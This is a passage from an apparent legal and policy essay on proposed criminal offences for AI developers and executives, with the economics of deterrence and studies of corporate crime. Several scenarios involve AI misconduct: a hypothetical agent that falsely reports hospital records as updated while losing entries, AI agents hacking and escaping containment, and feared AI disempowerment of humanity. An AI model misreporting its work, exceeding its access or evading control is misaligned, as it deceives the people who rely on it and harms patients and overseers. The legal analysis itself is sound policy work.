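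A court should treat a frank system card as good evidence of what the executive knew and some evidence that she took care, but not as proof that the release was a crime. It should also look at what she did afterwards, because the card records only what the developer knew on the day of release. If forty hospitals then complain that the agent has lost entries from patients' records, and she leaves it running unchanged, the complaints will matter more to the prosecutor than the card.

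## Proposed crimes for AI developers and their executives

Under most of the older tests, an AI executive would not be criminally liable today, because her company would have committed no crime for which she could share liability. Legislators and lawyers have begun proposing crimes that would fill this gap. The table shows the main proposals as of early December 2026.

| Proposal | Who could be guilty | Of what | State of mind or defence | Maximum penalty | Status |
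|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act (US Senate) | Operators and developers of AI agents | Hacking damage by the agent | Operators: knowledge. Developers: knew or should have known that it could hack, and lacked reasonable safeguards | Not announced | Announced in October 2026 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US Congress) | Any person or entity | Building or deploying superintelligence, or breaking a pause on advanced AI | Not announced | 20 years in prison; "corporate death penalty" | Proposed in September 2026 |
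| GUARD Act (US Senate) | Anyone who makes or offers certain chatbots | Creating a risk that the chatbot will draw minors into sexual conduct | Knowledge or recklessness | Fine of $100,000 per offence | Introduced in October 2025 |
| Florida attorney general's proposal | AI companies, and possibly people who own or profit from the system | Crimes in which a chatbot takes part | Unclear | Not settled | Proposed in September 2026 |
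| Darryl Slabe's offence | Companies | Serious harm by an AI system they developed and deployed | Defence of reasonable precautions | Not specified | Published in August 2026; not a bill |
| Italy's Law 132 of 2025 | Individuals; organisations face a parallel liability | Omitting AI safety measures and so creating danger | Intent or negligence | Left to a government decree | In force, but the crimes need a decree |

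### The Hawley–Murphy bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to cover AI agents. Their bill sets separate tests for developers, who build an agent, and operators, who run it. According to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and did not put reasonable safeguards in place.

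This would remove the main obstacle to prosecuting a company over an attack like the one on Hugging Face, because prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone intended the break-in. The knowledge requirement would be easy to prove. Frontier developers test their models for hacking ability and often publish the results, and a developer that ran no tests would still meet the requirement because it should have known what its model could do. Almost every trial would therefore be about whether the safeguards were reasonable.

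"Should have known" is a lower standard than the recklessness Hawley first described. Shortly before he released the details, Roll Call reported that the bill would make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. A developer that should have known of a risk may only have been careless, and carelessness alone is not a crime under the existing Act.

The operator test is harder to interpret. In 葉's account, an operator is liable if it knows that its agent will recklessly cause damage. Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*, describes liability for "knowingly running" an agent that recklessly causes damage. Suppose a power company buys an agent to manage its computers and the agent attacks a supplier. Under 葉's version, the company is guilty only if it expected the damage, while under Mills's it may be enough that the company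 knew it was running the agent. Both versions apply "recklessly" to the agent, which has no state of mind in law. The senators could avoid this problem by making the test whether the operator was reckless.

Murphy has said that executives could go to jail if their companies' products cause damage, but the published descriptions of the bill cover operators and developers and don't mention executives separately. The existing Act applies to individuals as well as companies, so a prosecutor might argue that a chief executive who personally ordered a test was an operator. Otherwise the prosecutor would have to rely on the general federal rule about people who aid a crime or wilfully cause it. An executive who approved weak safeguards but did not want an attack would probably not be guilty under that rule, and only the company would be.

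The AI bill is less clear about officers' liability than the Clean Water Act, which counts "any responsible corporate officer" among the persons who can commit its crimes. A similar line in the AI bill would settle whether officers are covered, but the bill should also specify whether an officer must have known that the safeguards were weak.

The senators have not announced maximum sentences. If they used the Act's existing penalty for reckless damage, a first offence could bring up to five years in prison, which would be severe for a developer that was merely careless. 葉 also reports that federal and state attorneys general could prosecute operators and developers who conspire or attempt to hack. State prosecutors do not normally enforce federal criminal law, so the final text may let states bring only civil suits.

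### Banning superintelligence

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would punish people for building a superintelligent system even if it never harmed anyone. Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill defines superintelligence as an AI system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers any system capable of planning and carrying out actions that disempower humanity, such as overthrowing the US government.

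The bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written rules and started reviewing models. Anyone who tried to break or get round the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. A company could face the "corporate death penalty", which presumably means the government would dissolve it.

A crime of this kind would be much easier to prosecute than the others. The prosecutor would not have to prove that a release caused a death or decide whether an agent resembles an employee, and he could act before a disaster. He could also charge the chief executive directly, because approving the training of a banned system would be her own act. In *R v Boal*, the English court refused to let a clause about company officers "strike at underlings", but this wording would cover junior engineers too, because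 an engineer who starts a training run is a "person".

The definition is the bill's weakest part. The sponsors compare their penalty with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, but it is harder for a developer to tell whether a model meets the definition than for an engineer to tell whether he is building a nuclear weapon. A prosecutor could argue that the best models of 2026 already match people at a broad range of tasks, and the defence could list many tasks at which they do not. The words "can easily be modified" would also require a developer to predict what other people could do with its model.

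The summary does not specify what a defendant would have to know. When the penalty is heavy, American courts usually presume that Congress meant to require a guilty mind, as the Supreme Court did in *Staples*, a case about an automatic rifle. If courts applied that presumption here, prosecutors would have to show that the executive knew the system had the abilities that brought it within the ban. This might be difficult before training was finished, because developers cannot fully predict what a model will be able to do.

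The pause would be easier to enforce if the final text defined "advanced" development by something measurable, such as the amount of computing power used in training. An executive who continued past that threshold would have had fair warning, like a manager who defies an order from Ofcom under Britain's Online Safety Act.

The three American bills in the table will each lapse unless passed before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Their sponsors could reintroduce them in the next Congress, which will be more favourable. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. But most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome determined opposition, and President Trump could veto any bill that passed.

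### Florida's chatbot accomplice

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has proposed making AI companies criminally liable when their chatbots take part in crimes. According to Forkast, the proposal builds on the state's law on accomplices and could cover those who own, control, distribute or profit from the system.

The proposal needs to specify whose state of mind matters. If Florida kept its rule that an accomplice must intend the crime, a company would almost never be guilty. If the state dropped that rule and judged only the chatbot's words, a company could be guilty for one dangerous answer in several billion, even if the company had taken every sensible precaution. The list of people covered is also too wide, because taken literally it would include shareholders and app stores.

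The GUARD Act, which Sen. Josh Hawley introduced in the US Senate, avoids part of this problem. *Hawley Bill to Protect Children from AI Chatbots Gains New Cosponsors* (2025), from Hawley's office, describes new crimes for companies whose AI solicits or produces sexual content with minors. As introduced, the bill would apply to a person who makes or offers a chatbot knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it poses such a risk. A prosecutor would therefore examine what people at the company knew about the product, without having to treat the chatbot as a criminal. But the only penalty is a fine, which a large company could easily pay.

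Florida could use the same test for violent crime, under which a company would not be liable if nobody there had foreseen the problem. Uthmeier's proposal would still have to pass the legislature, whose next regular session begins in March 2027.

### A crime of failing to prevent harm

Slabe's proposal is the most carefully argued of these, but it would create an offence only for companies. The prosecutor would have to prove that the company developed and deployed an AI system that caused harm above a threshold set in the statute. Deployment would include internal use, so the offence would cover harm from internal tests as well as from public releases. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent the harm.

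Slabe considers a simpler solution from the law professor Mihailis Diamantis. If a company controls an AI and benefits from what it does, Diamantis would treat the AI's conduct as the company's, much as American law already treats an employee's. Courts could infer a guilty state of mind from a pattern of harmful conduct. Slabe objects that this would make the company's safeguards irrelevant to its guilt, and that prosecutors might struggle to prove a pattern.

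He also rejects strict criminal liability, except perhaps for breaches such as missing a reporting deadline. He argues that convicting a company that had done everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction is meant to express. This argument is persuasive for serious crimes. Civil law can make a careful company pay for the harm it causes without convicting it.

Slabe does not say how serious the harm would have to be. The offence would not have covered the July intrusion if it required a death, but prosecutors could have charged several companies in 2026 if any unauthorised access to data were enough. He does not propose a maximum fine either, but he wants courts to be able to withdraw a model or put a company on probation while it improves its safeguards.

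Slabe would charge the company because he models his proposal on Britain's offence of failing to prevent fraud, which judges the organisation's precautions. He argues that a conviction also puts officers' careers and reputations at risk. That is partly true, but the directors of Lion Steel went free when their company pleaded guilty. As a policy adviser in Australia, Slabe led the introduction of harsher laws. Under these workplace manslaughter offences, officers can receive up to 25 years in prison if negligence causes a death.

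### Adding the officers

A legislature could extend Slabe's offence to executives by adding a clause on consent, connivance or neglect, like section 37 of Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act. The clause could apply if the agent that falsely reports hospital records as updated caused a patient's death and its developer could not prove that its precautions were reasonable.

Prosecutors would find it difficult to show that the chief executive consented to this offence. Consent requires knowledge of the material facts, including the patient's death, which had not happened when she approved the release. She could say that she had agreed only to sell an imperfect product. Parliament did not face this difficulty in the Bribery Act 2010, because its consent and connivance clause does not apply to the company's offence of failing to prevent bribery.

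The legislature could solve the problem by attaching the clause to the missing precautions rather than to the whole offence. The chief executive then consents if she knows that the agent has no automatic check on its work and approves the release anyway. She connives if she learns after the release that hospitals are not checking the records themselves and says nothing. She is neglectful if complaints about lost entries reach her and she does not ask what the engineers are doing about them.

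The burden of proof would need changing as well. Slabe would put it on the company because the company has the evidence. But an officer who had left the company, or whom it had decided to blame, would have to defend precautions without the documents that describe them. The House of Lords accepted a similar reverse burden in *Chargot*, when a breach of the general duties carried only a fine. If an officer could go to prison, prosecutors should have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the precautions were inadequate and that she was responsible for that.

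With those changes, the clause would allow courts to convict an executive who had tolerated a known fault, without punishing one whose company had been unlucky. Prison would be easier to justify for consent and connivance than for neglect, where a fine or disqualification would usually be enough.

### Italy's unfinished crimes

Italy's parliament passed Law 132 of 2025, which authorises the government to create offences of failing to adopt or update safety measures when producing, distributing or professionally using AI systems. The failure must cause a concrete danger to life, to public or individual safety, or to the security of the state, but nobody has to be hurt. The offences can cover negligence as well as intention.

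The law took effect on 10 October 2025 and gave the government twelve months to write the offences by decree. Prosecutors cannot charge anyone with them until such a decree is in force. The decree must also set out when individuals are liable, taking into account how much control they really had over the system.

These offences could have changed the result of a case like the one against Google's executives, whom the Italian courts acquitted partly because they had no duty to check users' videos. A duty to adopt safety measures would give prosecutors the element they lacked in that case. But the decree would still have to specify whether the duty fell on the chief executive, the head of safety or the engineer who ran the system, and South Korea's experience suggests that companies would argue about this for years.

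### An investor's case for personal liability

Giorgos Tsetis, who co-founded the hair supplement company Nutrafol, argues that AI executives should be personally liable because his own liability made him more careful. In Tsetis (2026), *no one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, he writes that an executive can learn what to test from a safety checklist, but personal liability makes her worry about what the list left out. His own liability also made him want to hear about problems early. American law treats supplements as a kind of food, so Tsetis could have been prosecuted under the same doctrine as John Park of Acme Markets, who was convicted.

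Tsetis wants consequences for executives who release a system knowing that it poses serious risks, underfund safety teams, ignore their warnings, or hide problems from regulators and the public, rather than for every failure. He does not say whether the consequences should be civil or criminal. This is a large omission, because civil and criminal liability would need different standards of proof and probably different states of mind.

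His examples also differ in how blameworthy they are. Hiding a problem from a regulator may already be obstruction, the crime for which Joe Sullivan of Uber was convicted. Knowingly releasing a dangerous system could amount to recklessness. Underfunding a safety team is harder to judge, because almost every team wants more money. South Korea makes the safety budget part of a chief executive's duty, but its courts have had to decide after each death how much would have been enough.

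Tsetis has invested in Anthropic, xAI, and companies that supply or use AI. He could therefore lose money if his argument led to the prosecution of those companies' executives or made them more cautious. But he believes that accountability would build public trust in AI, which could make his investments more valuable. Established companies can also afford lawyers and safety staff more easily than new competitors can. His evidence comes mainly from running one company, so it justifies taking the idea seriously but little more.

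### Civil penalties and a voluntary accord

The American states that have passed frontier AI laws chose civil penalties. California's law, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million from the company for each violation. Under New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, companies face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

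These amounts are small for a leading AI company. The duties are more useful, because they could support a clearer crime than most of those proposed. A legislature could make it an offence for an officer to knowingly let her company break its own published safety framework. She would have difficulty arguing that the standard was vague, because her company wrote it. Companies might respond by writing frameworks that promise very little, so a regulator would need the power to reject them.

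The accord that AI executives signed at the White House on 29 September commits companies to internal risk controls, independent audits and board oversight of safety, but it has no penalties. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) note in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trump had called warnings about AI safety a "hoax" earlier that month, and that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

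### Objections to the drafting

Critics of these bills can fairly complain that nobody knows what "reasonable safeguards" are. Several leading developers failed to contain their agents in 2026, so a prosecutor could not set the standard simply by comparing the defendant with its competitors. Johnson points out that lawyers and security researchers had long criticised the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act as too broad. The new developer test could make it broader still. For example, it could cover a student who publishes an agent for finding security flaws, because the student knows that the agent can hack.

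British safety law has used a similar phrase, "reasonably practicable", since 1974, but employers can consult codes of practice approved by the regulator. A court can treat failure to follow a code as proof of a breach unless the employer shows that it complied in some other way. Similar codes would make an American AI offence much fairer. They would have to change quickly, because a containment method that is adequate now might not hold a more capable model a few months later.

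Vague offences also make selective prosecution easier. If most of the industry has had similar failures, a prosecutor can choose almost any company to charge. Florida's attorney general is an elected politician, and the federal attorney general answers to a president who has close relations with some AI executives. Democrats have also given their opponents reasons to worry. On election night, when a social media user suggested "televised trials" of technology executives, Senator Ed Markey replied with a joke about how many subpoenas his party would be printing. Requiring an independent safety regulator to refer each case would reduce this risk, though the United States would first have to create such a regulator for AI.

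The effect on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, is harder to deal with. 葉 reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban such models, arguing that they strengthen defences and make AI more transparent. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, doubts this. Neither the Hawley–Murphy bill nor Slabe's offence is a ban. But once a developer publishes the weights, it cannot monitor how people use them or fix every copy, and users can remove the model's safeguards. If a court decided that removable safeguards were not reasonable, publishing any model with serious hacking abilities would be a crime.

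That may be the right result for the most dangerous models, but it would be a bad rule for weaker ones, which help researchers and small companies and add little to what criminals can already do. Congress should draw the line, because otherwise a jury will have to do it after an attack. A fair statute would also treat a developer whose safeguards failed differently from one whose safeguards somebody else deliberately removed. In the second case, liability would depend partly on how easily the developer could have foreseen the removal.

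Other opponents want no new rules at all. At Hawley's hearing, Republican senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed the need to compete with China. Even civil liability can be controversial. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argued that American AI and the economy would be set back by two Hawley bills, one of which would let people sue over harm from AI products.

The White House says it prefers lawsuits to new rules. Stanciuc quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent telling Congress that the best guarantee of safety is "that the creators are liable for what they build and generate". But existing law may not make developers liable when an AI agent acts by itself. Representative Lori Trahan has drafted a bill, the CLAIM Act, to change this. According to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue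 AI developers, and a developer could have to pay even if it had taken reasonable care.

A law like Trahan's would do more for victims than any of the proposed crimes, but only if victims were willing to sue. After the July attack, Hugging Face formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage instead of suing, which Slabe considers a rational choice for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry. A prosecutor would not need Hugging Face's permission to bring a case.

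## Would the threat of prosecution change decisions to release AI?

The criminal offenses proposed for AI developers would prevent harm only if they changed what executives decide before a release. For decades, economists have studied the similar question of whether it helps to punish the people inside a company when the law already punishes the company.

### Why fining the company may not be enough

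When a company pays a fine, the money comes from its shareholders, most of whom had no say in the decision. An executive loses money mainly through her own shares. If she owns 2% of the company, a $1 billion fine costs her about $20 million, and if she owns none, she may lose only a bonus or her job. Arlen and Kraakman (1997) point out in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* that managers of publicly traded companies bear much of the cost of preventing wrongdoing but do not directly bear the company's liability for it.

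Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, use an example to show why a company may be unable to make its staff careful. Suppose an employee can take precautions that cost him $2,000 and cut the chance of a $500,000 accident from 4% to 1%. The precautions are worthwhile because they reduce the expected damage by $15,000. The company has to pay for accidents, so it wants him to be careful, but the worst it can do is withhold his wages. He will work only if he expects to end up with $30,000, so the company offers him $32,323 for a year without an accident. If he is careful, he averages $30,000 after paying for the precautions. If he is careless, he loses his wages more often but saves the $2,000 and averages $31,030, so he is better off being careless.

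Now suppose that the state can also take $100,000 from him after an accident, money that the company could not have collected. The company must raise his wage to $33,333 to compensate him for the risk. He would now average only $28,000 if he were careless, so he takes care. The company gains too, because its total cost for his work, including accidents, falls from $50,000 to $38,000 or less. When even the state cannot collect a large enough fine, prison may be the next best threat, as Segerson and Tietenberg (1992) argue.

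Polinsky and Shavell were thinking of people with modest assets. They wrote that even a chief executive was unlikely to be worth several million dollars, except perhaps at a very large corporation. The founder of a leading AI company may be worth billions, but she often controls the company, so nobody inside it can credibly threaten to withhold her pay.

The company may also want to take the risk, because its losses stop when its money runs out. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. A company worth $1 trillion that caused that much damage could pay for about a sixteenth of it, and its owners would have no financial reason to worry about the rest. An executive can still fear prison even if the damage would bankrupt her company. *The Executive Internalization Approach to High Risk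 Corporate Behavior* (Steinbuch, 2006–2007) argues more generally that holding only the company liable is inefficient when somebody recklessly sells an excessively risky product.

Friedman would instead make the other frontier developers pay any damages the responsible company could not, with the riskiest developers paying most. Each would then have a reason to watch its rivals and share safety tools with them. The idea is attractive for disasters whose damages the industry could cover, and nobody would have to prove what an executive knew. But as Friedman accepts, it works only if courts hold the responsible company liable, which is uncertain when an AI agent acts by itself. An executive would still lose no more than her job and the value of her shares.

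### Why the company still has to be liable

Punishing only individuals would not work either. Arlen and Kraakman explain that employees can rarely pay for the harm they cause, and that a company can often find and discipline a wrongdoer more cheaply than the state can. Coffee (2022) thinks that senior executives respond to the threat of punishment but are much harder for prosecutors to identify and convict. A company that faces its own penalty has more reason to investigate its executives and hand over the evidence, at least if those executives don't control its defence.

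Polinsky and Shavell would apply different tests to the company and the individual. The company should pay for the harm even if it was careful, so that its prices reflect the full cost of its products. The individual should be punished only if he fell below a reasonable standard of care. This gives him a strong incentive to meet the standard, because he then avoids punishment. If the threat works and courts make no mistakes, nobody goes to prison. This reasoning supports New Zealand's due diligence duty better than it supports the American food and drug doctrine, under which a careful officer can be convicted.

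Multiplying the company's fine instead would add little, Polinsky and Shavell argue, once the company already expects to pay for all the harm it causes. They make an exception for companies that may escape detection, and say the fine should then equal the harm divided by the chance of catching them. For example, if the harm is $100 million and regulators catch one offender in four, the fine should be $400 million. This formula doesn't help with a catastrophe, because the company could not pay even a fine equal to the harm.

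### A simple model of the decision

Suppose an executive gains G by releasing a model now instead of waiting until it is safer. The release has a probability h of causing harm for which prosecutors could charge her. If the harm happens, a court convicts her with probability c. A conviction costs her J, which includes any fine, her lost career and whatever she would pay to stay out of prison. The threat deters her only if:

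h × c × J > G

The following numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose an executive would gain $50 million from releasing an AI system, the release has a 2% chance of causing harm, and she has a 10% chance of being convicted if it does. Her overall chance of conviction is then one in 500, so a conviction would have to be worse for her than losing $25 billion to outweigh the gain, and hardly any punishment is that severe.

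Now suppose the offence is exposing people to the risk, and that she faces a 30% chance of conviction whether or not harm follows. For the threat to deter her, J then only has to exceed about $167 million. A billionaire might well pay that much to avoid several years in prison.

A 30% chance of conviction is a high estimate, given how rarely prosecutors have charged the heads of large companies. If the chance were 1%, J would have to exceed $5 billion. But an executive can often obey a safety law without giving up the whole release. If she could fix the fault and make a conviction very unlikely by waiting a month, at a cost to her of $5 million, she would weigh the threat against $5 million instead of $50 million.

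| Offence | What obeying the law costs her | Chance of conviction if she disobeys | J must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causing harm | $50 million | 0.2% | $25 billion |
| Causing harm | $5 million | 0.2% | $2.5 billion |
| Exposing people to risk | $50 million | 1% | $5 billion |
| Exposing people to risk | $50 million | 30% | $167 million |
| Exposing people to risk | $5 million | 30% | $17 million |

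The threat of prosecution is more likely to make an executive finish a test or add a safeguard than abandon a product. An exposure offence makes the threat much stronger, provided that prosecutors use it.

The model leaves out differences in how people respond to risk, such as whether they dread a slight chance of prison or ignore it. Arlen and Kraakman cite evidence that a likely small penalty deters people more than an unlikely large one, even when the expected penalty is the same. This is another argument for an exposure offence. The model also leaves out the damage that an arrest or a police search can do to an executive's reputation long before a verdict. She may therefore fear an investigation that would probably end in acquittal.

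The most important omission is that an executive may sincerely believe the release is safe. If she thinks the chance of harm is 0.01% instead of 2%, the threat of punishment for causing harm seems 200 times weaker to her. The deterrent effect of an exposure offence depends less on her optimism about the model, because she has to consider whether a court would find her safeguards adequate, though she may be optimistic about that too.

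Arlen and Kornhauser (2022), in *Battle for our Souls*, argue that people rely largely on intuition rather than calculation when they make decisions, and that the law can deter by expressing social condemnation as well as by threatening a penalty. A new criminal offence might therefore affect what engineers and directors think is acceptable, even if none of them has made such a calculation.

### A catastrophe that no court survives

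Some AI researchers fear a disaster that would kill most people or permanently remove humans from power. No court would then be able to convict anyone. In the model, the chance of conviction (c) would be zero, so a harsher sentence (a higher J) would add no deterrence.

An executive already has a strong reason to avoid a disaster that would kill her and her family. If she releases the AI anyway, she presumably thinks such a disaster is very unlikely, or expects a competitor to take the same risk if she does not. The threat of prison gives her no reason to change either belief.

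The law would have to punish conduct that prosecutors can prove while the courts are still working, such as training a dangerous model without adequate containment or defying a regulator's order to stop. In the same way, traffic law already lets police arrest a drunk driver who has not hit anyone, without showing that he would have.

Punishment after the event could still help prevent smaller disasters, in which many people die but the courts survive. Prosecution would be especially useful if the company could not pay its victims, because a further fine would then have no effect.

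### What studies of corporate crime have found

*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 265 studies of how laws, regulators and punishments affect corporate offending, and averaged the results of studies with similar designs. The largest group on punishments and offending by individuals contained eleven results, with an average correlation of 0.029, where zero means no relationship and one means a perfect relationship. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.08 to 0.14, so the figures are compatible with a modest deterrent effect or with none.

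Only four of the review's 25 averages were statistically significant. Two of those, correlations of about 0.10 for individuals and 0.11 for companies, came from studies that combined several kinds of intervention. Where the review could compare designs, experiments found less deterrence than other studies, which suggests that some of the more encouraging results come from weak methods.

Some of the same researchers later analysed 80 results from 58 studies in *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016). They again found the most consistent effects when authorities combined several measures. They also thought that regular inspections, together with education or cooperation, might substantially reduce offending by companies.

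Corporate offenders usually face a low risk of detection and mild penalties, so most of the research concerns weak threats. These results therefore do not prove that executives ignore serious ones. An AI offence that prosecutors never used would be another weak threat, and the research gives little reason to expect it to have much effect on release decisions.

Cooperation has not always worked better than punishment. *Why Do Corporations Obey Environmental Law?* (Simpson, Garner and Gibbs, 2007) found little evidence in company records that either deterred violations. In a book on corporate crime, Simpson concludes that cooperation works best with most companies, but that regulators need punishment in reserve for managers who respond mainly to what they stand to gain or lose. There are so few frontier developers that a regulator could know each one well. But it would need staff who understood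 the models, and the developers can pay such people far more.

### Experiments with managers

In *An Empirical Assessment of Corporate Environmental Crime-Control Strategies* (2013), Simpson, Gibbs and colleagues gave 161 people with business experience stories about managers who broke pollution rules. One manager ignored an official order, and another released toxic waste into a river. The researchers varied details such as whether a superior had told the manager to do it, and asked the participants how likely they were to act the same way.

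In 70% of the 237 responses, participants said there was no chance they would commit the offence. Those who thought legal punishment likely and serious were less willing to offend (correlation −0.28). The correlation was −0.39 for informal consequences, such as losing a job or the respect of business associates. But people who expected the offence to help their career were more willing to commit it (correlation 0.35).

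People who dislike pollution may also expect the law to punish it severely, so these correlations do not show that fear of punishment held anyone back. The sample was also unusual. Simpson and her co-authors approached 48 manufacturers for one part of the study and ended up with employees from two, and about 12% of the people they wrote to for the other part logged into the survey. The result about careers is worrying for AI, because an executive who releases a new product first can expect far greater rewards than a plant manager who saves money on waste.

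Another survey of American managers, *Why managers fail to do the right thing*, reports that the threat of legal action had no direct effect on their willingness to break the law. Their view of whether the act was ethical did have an effect, and the legal threat seemed to work partly by influencing that view. This fits Arlen and Kornhauser's theory and suggests that a new crime would have less influence on an executive who believed she had a moral duty to build powerful AI before somebody worse did.

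Huo and Sooy, in *The Effect of Sanction Target on Managers' Compliance with Regulations*, tested whether it matters who pays a fine. At a Canadian business school, they put 369 participants, with an average age of 19.5, into groups of three to play a manager, a coworker and an investor. The rules required the manager to give all the firm's profit to the investor, but inspectors enforced only 80%. A manager who kept everything risked an audit and a fine. In one version of the game only the manager would pay the fine, while in the other the coworker would pay too.

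| What the manager gave the investor | Only the manager risked a fine | The coworker risked one too |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, as the rule required | 24% | 9% |
| The 80% that inspectors enforced | 47% | 71% |
| Nothing | 29% | 20% |

The difference in the last row was not statistically significant. Huo and Sooy explain the first row by arguing that managers who had protected a coworker felt they had behaved well enough and thought less about the investor. An AI company executive might similarly persuade herself that she had done her duty by protecting her staff from a fine, even though the public was still in danger.

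The experiment somewhat supports targeting individuals, but the managers in both versions risked a fine themselves, so it did not test fining only the company. The managers also earned about six Canadian dollars on average, whereas an executive with billions at stake has much more reason to look for a way around the rule.

### Signed accounts, inspections and publicity

After frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. It requires a listed company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify its accounts, and executives who wilfully sign a false certificate can face up to 20 years in prison. A similar law for AI could make the chief executive certify that a model had passed the required tests and that its safeguards were in place.

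Researchers have mostly examined how investors reacted when executives certified their companies' accounts. In the summer of 2002, the American financial regulator ordered the heads of more than 900 large companies to swear that their accounts were accurate. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007) found that the stock market barely responded. Hirtle (2006) studied 42 bank holding companies and found that their share prices rose when their executives certified, perhaps because outsiders find banks' accounts hard to judge. AI models are also hard for outsiders to judge. But share prices reflect what investors believe, and neither study could establish whether fear of prison had made the accounts more honest.

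Signing a false certification does not prove that an executive committed a crime. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth was the first chief executive charged under the Sarbanes-Oxley certification rule, and a jury acquitted him in 2005 even though five of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to fraud. An AI executive who signed a safety certification could likewise claim that her engineers had misled her, though she would find it harder to claim that nobody had asked her to check.

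The evidence on inspections is stronger, because inspectors in California chose some workplaces at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that inspectors had not visited. Injuries fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, with no detectable loss of jobs. Johnson (2020) estimated that one press release about serious safety violations improved compliance at other workplaces as much as 210 inspections would.

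Inspection should work fairly well for AI too. A regulator could keep inspectors at every frontier developer all year, which would be impossible for all of a country's building sites. That would make offences far more likely to be detected than usual. But inspectors would find it harder to tell whether a model has a hidden dangerous ability than whether a machine has a guard. Publicity would probably add less, because AI companies' failures already make headlines around the world.

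The evidence is weaker for the laws closest to the AI proposals. In South Korea, deaths did not clearly fall faster in the larger workplaces that the 2022 Act covered first than in smaller ones. British bankers reported that personal accountability had improved their behaviour, but they were answering a survey by their own regulator.

### A few rich companies in a race

Frontier AI differs from most of the industries in this research because a handful of companies are competing for enormous rewards. Friedman argues that the first company to sell a much better model could win customers, investors and political influence, so each has a reason to neglect safety even if all of them would prefer to slow down. He quotes Elon Musk, who said he had been dragging his feet on AI until he realised it was happening "whether I do it or not".

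Tsetis complains that AI leaders can make billions from release decisions while "risking nothing personally". If an executive expected to gain $5 billion from a release, even a 30% chance of conviction would deter her only if she considered conviction worse than losing about $17 billion. For decisions that large, a regulator with the power to block a release would be more reliable than a prosecutor, because it could stop the release however much she expected to gain.

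The threat of prosecution can reduce what a chief executive gains by releasing an AI first. A company that waits voluntarily may lose customers to its rivals, but if every chief executive faces the same risk of prison for releasing without safeguards, each has less reason to fear that the others will rush ahead. Waiting a month might then cost her $5 million instead of $50 million. This is probably the best economic argument for prosecution when companies are racing, but it depends on the law reaching all the serious competitors, including those in China.

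### Would executives stop looking for danger?

A threat of punishment can make it safer for an executive to know less. Suppose an untested model has a 2% chance of causing harm, and without a test report prosecutors would have a 10% chance of convicting her afterwards. Her risk of conviction is 0.2%. Testing and partly fixing the model would halve the chance of harm to 1%, but the report might raise the chance of conviction after harm to 40%. Her risk of conviction would then double to 0.4%, even though the public would be safer.

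Arlen and Kraakman identify the same problem for companies, since a company that monitors its staff uncovers offences it then has to pay for. They would reduce the penalty for companies that monitor, investigate and report. Hamdani and Klement show that very harsh penalties on professional firms, such as the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, can also discourage monitoring. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research which found that the governance of Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster had encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge.

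The law can also make executives liable for failing to find out about risks, as New Zealand's due diligence duty does and as British law does once an officer has reason to inquire. If failing to test made a conviction after harm as likely as ignoring a test does, the executive's overall risk of conviction without the test would rise to 0.8%, twice her risk with it. This approach is convincing for tests that any competent developer would run, but weaker for new kinds of test, because a court can hardly blame an executive for omitting one that nobody had thought of. A legislature could help by requiring certain tests before release and by treating executives more leniently if they had acted on the results.

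Employees may also stop reporting mistakes if they expect the police to read the reports. American aviation has a partial solution. Pilots who report their own unintentional errors to a confidential NASA system within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, although this protection does not cover crimes or accidents. AI engineers could have similar protection for reporting a containment failure or a bad test result, but it should not extend to a chief executive who reads the report and does nothing. Coffee sensibly adds that companies should earn leniency only through objective conduct that helps to deter offences.

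### Blaming juniors and losing careful leaders

A company under investigation may offer prosecutors an engineer in place of an executive, since the engineer carried out the release and his messages are easy to find. But subordinates often do what they are told. *Why managers fail to do the right thing* reports that managers were more willing to break the law when a supervisor ordered it. Punishing only the engineer would leave the person who gave the order free to give it to the engineer's replacement.

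A law can reduce this danger by applying only to people with real authority and requiring each company to name in advance the executive who approves releases. It could also protect employees who object in writing. South Korean companies have tried to shift responsibility to safety chiefs, so the named executive should have the power to stop a release and the budget to make it safe.

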